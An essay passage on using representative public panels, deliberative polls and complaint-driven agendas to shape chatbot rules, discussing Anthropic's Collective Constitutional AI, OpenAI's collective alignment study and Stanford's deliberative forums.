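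Quotas can also miss combinations of characteristics, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. A panel of 100 with 50 women and 50 people under 40 could consist of 50 older women and 50 younger men, with no women under 40. Adding a quota for every combination becomes impractical, since five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations.

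Many different panels usually meet the same quotas, so it also matters how the algorithm chooses among them. Some algorithms make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* instead makes the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one fits, but much faster. Organisers can also set each volunteer's chance first, then make the choice of panel as random as those chances allow. None of these methods can include people who declined to take part.

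### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares pairs of answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices help train the chatbot. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could supply the principles.

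For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 Americans to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow that. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a trial without this filter produced poor data. A survey earlier that year had found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

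1. The researchers started the process with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. Participants voted on statements in a modified version of Polis. After 30 votes they could add their own.
3. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that a constitution couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275.
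4. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies a statement's support across opinion groups, and took the best-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged statements that expressed the same idea and reworded them as instructions to a model.

The software found two opinion groups, and the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement would reach that score with about 85 percent support in both groups. The procedure also merged similar statements, deliberately ignoring how many people had submitted the same idea.

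About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
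| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess and come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution rated 22 points higher, which means it would win about 53 percent of comparisons. That gap was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

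The two models also behaved differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model more often declined to give opinions on political questions. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so they could only show that the differences in behaviour were consistent with the differences in wording.

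Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from this process to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and that this reduced stereotype bias. The principle is that the models should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Its addition is the clearest evidence that a public panel changed a deployed chatbot, but most of the other principles were those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

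People with disabilities are a minority of any representative sample, but a rule that helps them passed a process with equal votes because most other participants supported it too. Equal counting can therefore protect a serious interest when people who don't share it recognise it. People who rate a chatbot's responses have no occasion to do this.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Polis's formula softens the majority's power, since the smaller opinion group, with 386 people, could block a statement that the larger group of 708 loved. But the formula protects only groups that the software can detect from their votes. People who use screen readers probably disagree with one another about free speech and politeness as much as everyone else does, so the software would spread them across both groups, and they could not block a statement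 as a group.

### Comparing people's choices with OpenAI's rules

In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether their judgements would match its Model Spec, the set of rules that describes how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

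In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time, which makes the 80 percent less impressive. The model had also trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

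Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To find possible new rules, OpenAI had both a researcher and a language model review the participants' choices and reasons. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading everything by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

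The proposals then went to an internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises three of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted. The rule now applies to any politician, party or campaign |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass political targeting |
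| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Postponed until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified something it already allowed, while the other two would have let its models do something new. OpenAI had a valid reason for caution, because participants judged each answer separately and didn't have to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. But OpenAI could have explained that risk and asked them again. It also didn't show them its final proposals, so it can't be sure it interpreted their choices correctly.

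OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. Changing the document is an important step, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's behavior changed. The company has since said it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Opinions before and after discussion

Participants in OpenAI's study worked alone. A deliberative poll asks people the same questions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it, to find out what they would think if they had time to consider it.

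Participants in the Stanford poll in October 2023 received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots. They met in small groups over video, where software managed the speaking order and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts. Another 1,108 people completed both surveys without taking part, so the researchers could check whether opinions would have changed anyway. The table gives the share of participants who favoured each of four proposals before and after discussion, weighted to match each country's population.

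| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations to improve the service, even without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Use people's online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
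| Remind users with every answer that they are talking to a bot | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |

In every country, discussion reduced support for using conversations secretly. In three of them, it also made constant reminders much less popular, perhaps because participants thought about what using them would be like. Most participants in those three countries came to prefer a notice at sign-up or from time to time. A company that relied on the first survey would have overestimated demand for constant reminders, at least among people willing to attend.

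The countries still disagreed about personalisation after discussion. About two-thirds of Brazilians favoured using people's online activity, compared with a third of Germans. The average across the four countries would be near 50 percent, which is reasonably close to the Spanish and American figures but far from the Brazilian and German ones. A majority in every country supported the proposal when it required the user's permission.

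Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the poll as a complement to advice from experts and others. Stanford has since run more of these polls. One brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about things such as jobs and housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

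A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

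Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists these findings but doesn't name any product that changed because of them. The findings may have influenced the companies' decisions, but outsiders can't tell. It would help if companies said before a forum which decisions were still open, and afterwards what they had decided and why.

Recruited samples can also supply training data directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries to annotate Meta's Community Alignment dataset, and that these annotators showed only a slight preference for agreeable answers. Recruiting annotators gives ordinary users more influence over a reward model than waiting for them to press thumbs up, though paid annotators may care less about an answer than the person who needed it.

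### Who is missing from a thousand people

A representative panel contains small groups in proportion to their size, and the people most affected by a decision are often a small group. If one person in a thousand depends on a particular feature, a random panel of 1,000 will include one such person on average and has a 37 percent chance of including none. In the Anthropic experiment, each of the 275 statements received about 140 votes on average, so a group that makes up half a percent of the public would have supplied less than one vote per statement.

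Organisers can address this by oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the public would yield. Suppose the group makes up 1 percent of the public. An ordinary panel of 1,000 has about ten members from it, so any estimate of the group's opinion has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. If the organisers recruit 100 members of the group and 900 other people, the margin falls to about 10 points.

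To estimate what the whole public thinks, the organisers then have to count each of the 100 as 0.1 of a person and each of the 900 as 1.1, which returns the group to 1 percent of the total. Oversampling therefore lets organisers learn much more about what a small group wants, but it gives the group more votes only if they decide to leave out this correction.

Equal votes also don't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. In the example of 10,000 users, a random panel of 1,000 would include about 950 people who mildly prefer style X and 50 who strongly prefer style Y. The panel would correct for unequal participation, but style Y would still lose heavily, however much the 50 had at stake.

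Discussion can change the result, because members can vote for something other than their own convenience. If the 50 explain that style X makes the chatbot useless to them, 451 of the 950, nearly half, would have to change their minds for style Y to win, though they would lose little by switching. The outcome would then depend partly on how sympathetic and articulate the 50 are, and a group that other people dislike may get less consideration than its needs deserve.

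Organisers could also measure what is at stake by asking every panel member to complete the same tasks with both styles and recording how long they take with each. This would show roughly whether the minority's stake is more than 19 times the majority's, which is the break-even point. Time is only part of what matters, but it is harder to exaggerate than a rating out of 10. Members could also divide a budget of credits between several issues, as in quadratic voting. Because every member takes part, the result would not depend on who chose to vote.

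### Who asks the questions, and who understands them

A company can influence a panel's answer before the panel meets. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 poll, and OpenAI chose the prompts and answers that its participants judged. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but the researchers decided which ones were relevant. A panel that only compares four answers about political content can't say it would rather the company not train on users' conversations.

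Outside checks can reduce this influence. For the forum on AI agents, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, go further and call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI labs and national governments. They are mainly concerned with the speed of AI development, and doubt that evaluators can reassure a rival company or country when the labs engage them and define the risk limits they use. The same doubt applies to panels when a company pays for them and interprets the results itself.

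An independent assembly can't make a company carry out its recommendations, and it may lack information the company has, such as whether a safeguard works. A reasonable compromise is for an outside body to choose the questions and recruit the panel, while the company supplies evidence and promises to answer the recommendations publicly, much as US agencies answer significant comments.

People who know little about a product may also give poor answers. About 40 percent of the participants in the 2023 poll had never used ChatGPT. They were generally more cautious than users, especially about letting chatbots give offensive answers, but the two groups' views converged during the discussions. Discussion also reduced uncertainty. The share of German participants who didn't know whether entertainment chatbots should be unpredictable and edgy fell from 19 percent to 5 percent. By the end, more participants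 in every country had tried a chatbot.

People can have opinions on a subject they don't understand, and whoever writes the briefing materials has considerable power over people who are new to it. But excluding non-users, or people who have never heard of generative AI, would remove some of the people a decision affects, such as those a chatbot has falsely accused. It makes more sense to teach newcomers what they need to know for a particular question and leave technical questions, such as whether a filter works, to experts.

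### Letting complaints set the agenda

A panel of a thousand people can judge whether a trade-off is acceptable, but its members may never think of a fault that only screen reader users encounter. Complaints can reveal such faults, so a company could use them to decide what to ask and a panel to help decide the answer:

1. Staff sort complaints by problem, count the people who report each one and check a sample. They also review randomly chosen answers to find faults that nobody reports.
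2. Engineers fix confirmed dangers, such as wrong medical doses, without waiting for a vote. Questions that involve a real trade-off go to the panel.
3. People affected by the problem give evidence, including people who don't use the product. Organisers look for witnesses outside the groups that have already campaigned, because well-organised people are easier to find.
4. Organisers recruit a representative panel by lot and oversample the people most affected.
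5. The panel hears the evidence, discusses it and votes. The organisers publish the result for the whole panel and for the affected group, and the company explains what it will do.

Suppose 30 users send 3,000 complaints about emojis, and 40 users send one complaint each because their screen readers can't read the chatbot's tables. Ranking issues by number of complaints puts emojis first. In step 1, staff see that more people reported the tables and that these people can't use the answers at all, so the tables go on the agenda.

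The panel has 900 ordinary users and 100 screen reader users, who make up 1 percent of all users. In a first vote, 62 percent of the ordinary users want tables by default, but only 5 percent of the screen reader users do. The weighted result for all users is 61 percent in favour, which almost completely hides the minority's opposition. Publishing both groups' figures makes it visible. After hearing from people who can't read the tables, the panel might recommend that the chatbot ask each new user once which layout they need. Answering would take the majority a few seconds.

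The design still leaves room for bias. Staff who sort the complaints can hide an awkward subject by splitting it into ten small ones, so an outside auditor should be able to check their categories. Campaigners may send thousands of identical reports to get their issue on the agenda, although this wouldn't decide how the panel votes. If the panel rejects a change that the affected group badly needs, somebody still has to decide whether its vote is final. When the need is urgent, such as access to a service that everyone else can use, the company could treat the vote as advice on how to meet it, not whether to.

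Parts of this design already exist. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that held events in Geneva in 2026, wants to connect local assemblies of people affected by AI with citizen deliberation at the global level. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes an EU-funded project's policy brief, which urges organisers to plan for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. No AI company appears to have published a process that follows a problem from users' complaints through a representative panel to a measured change in its model.
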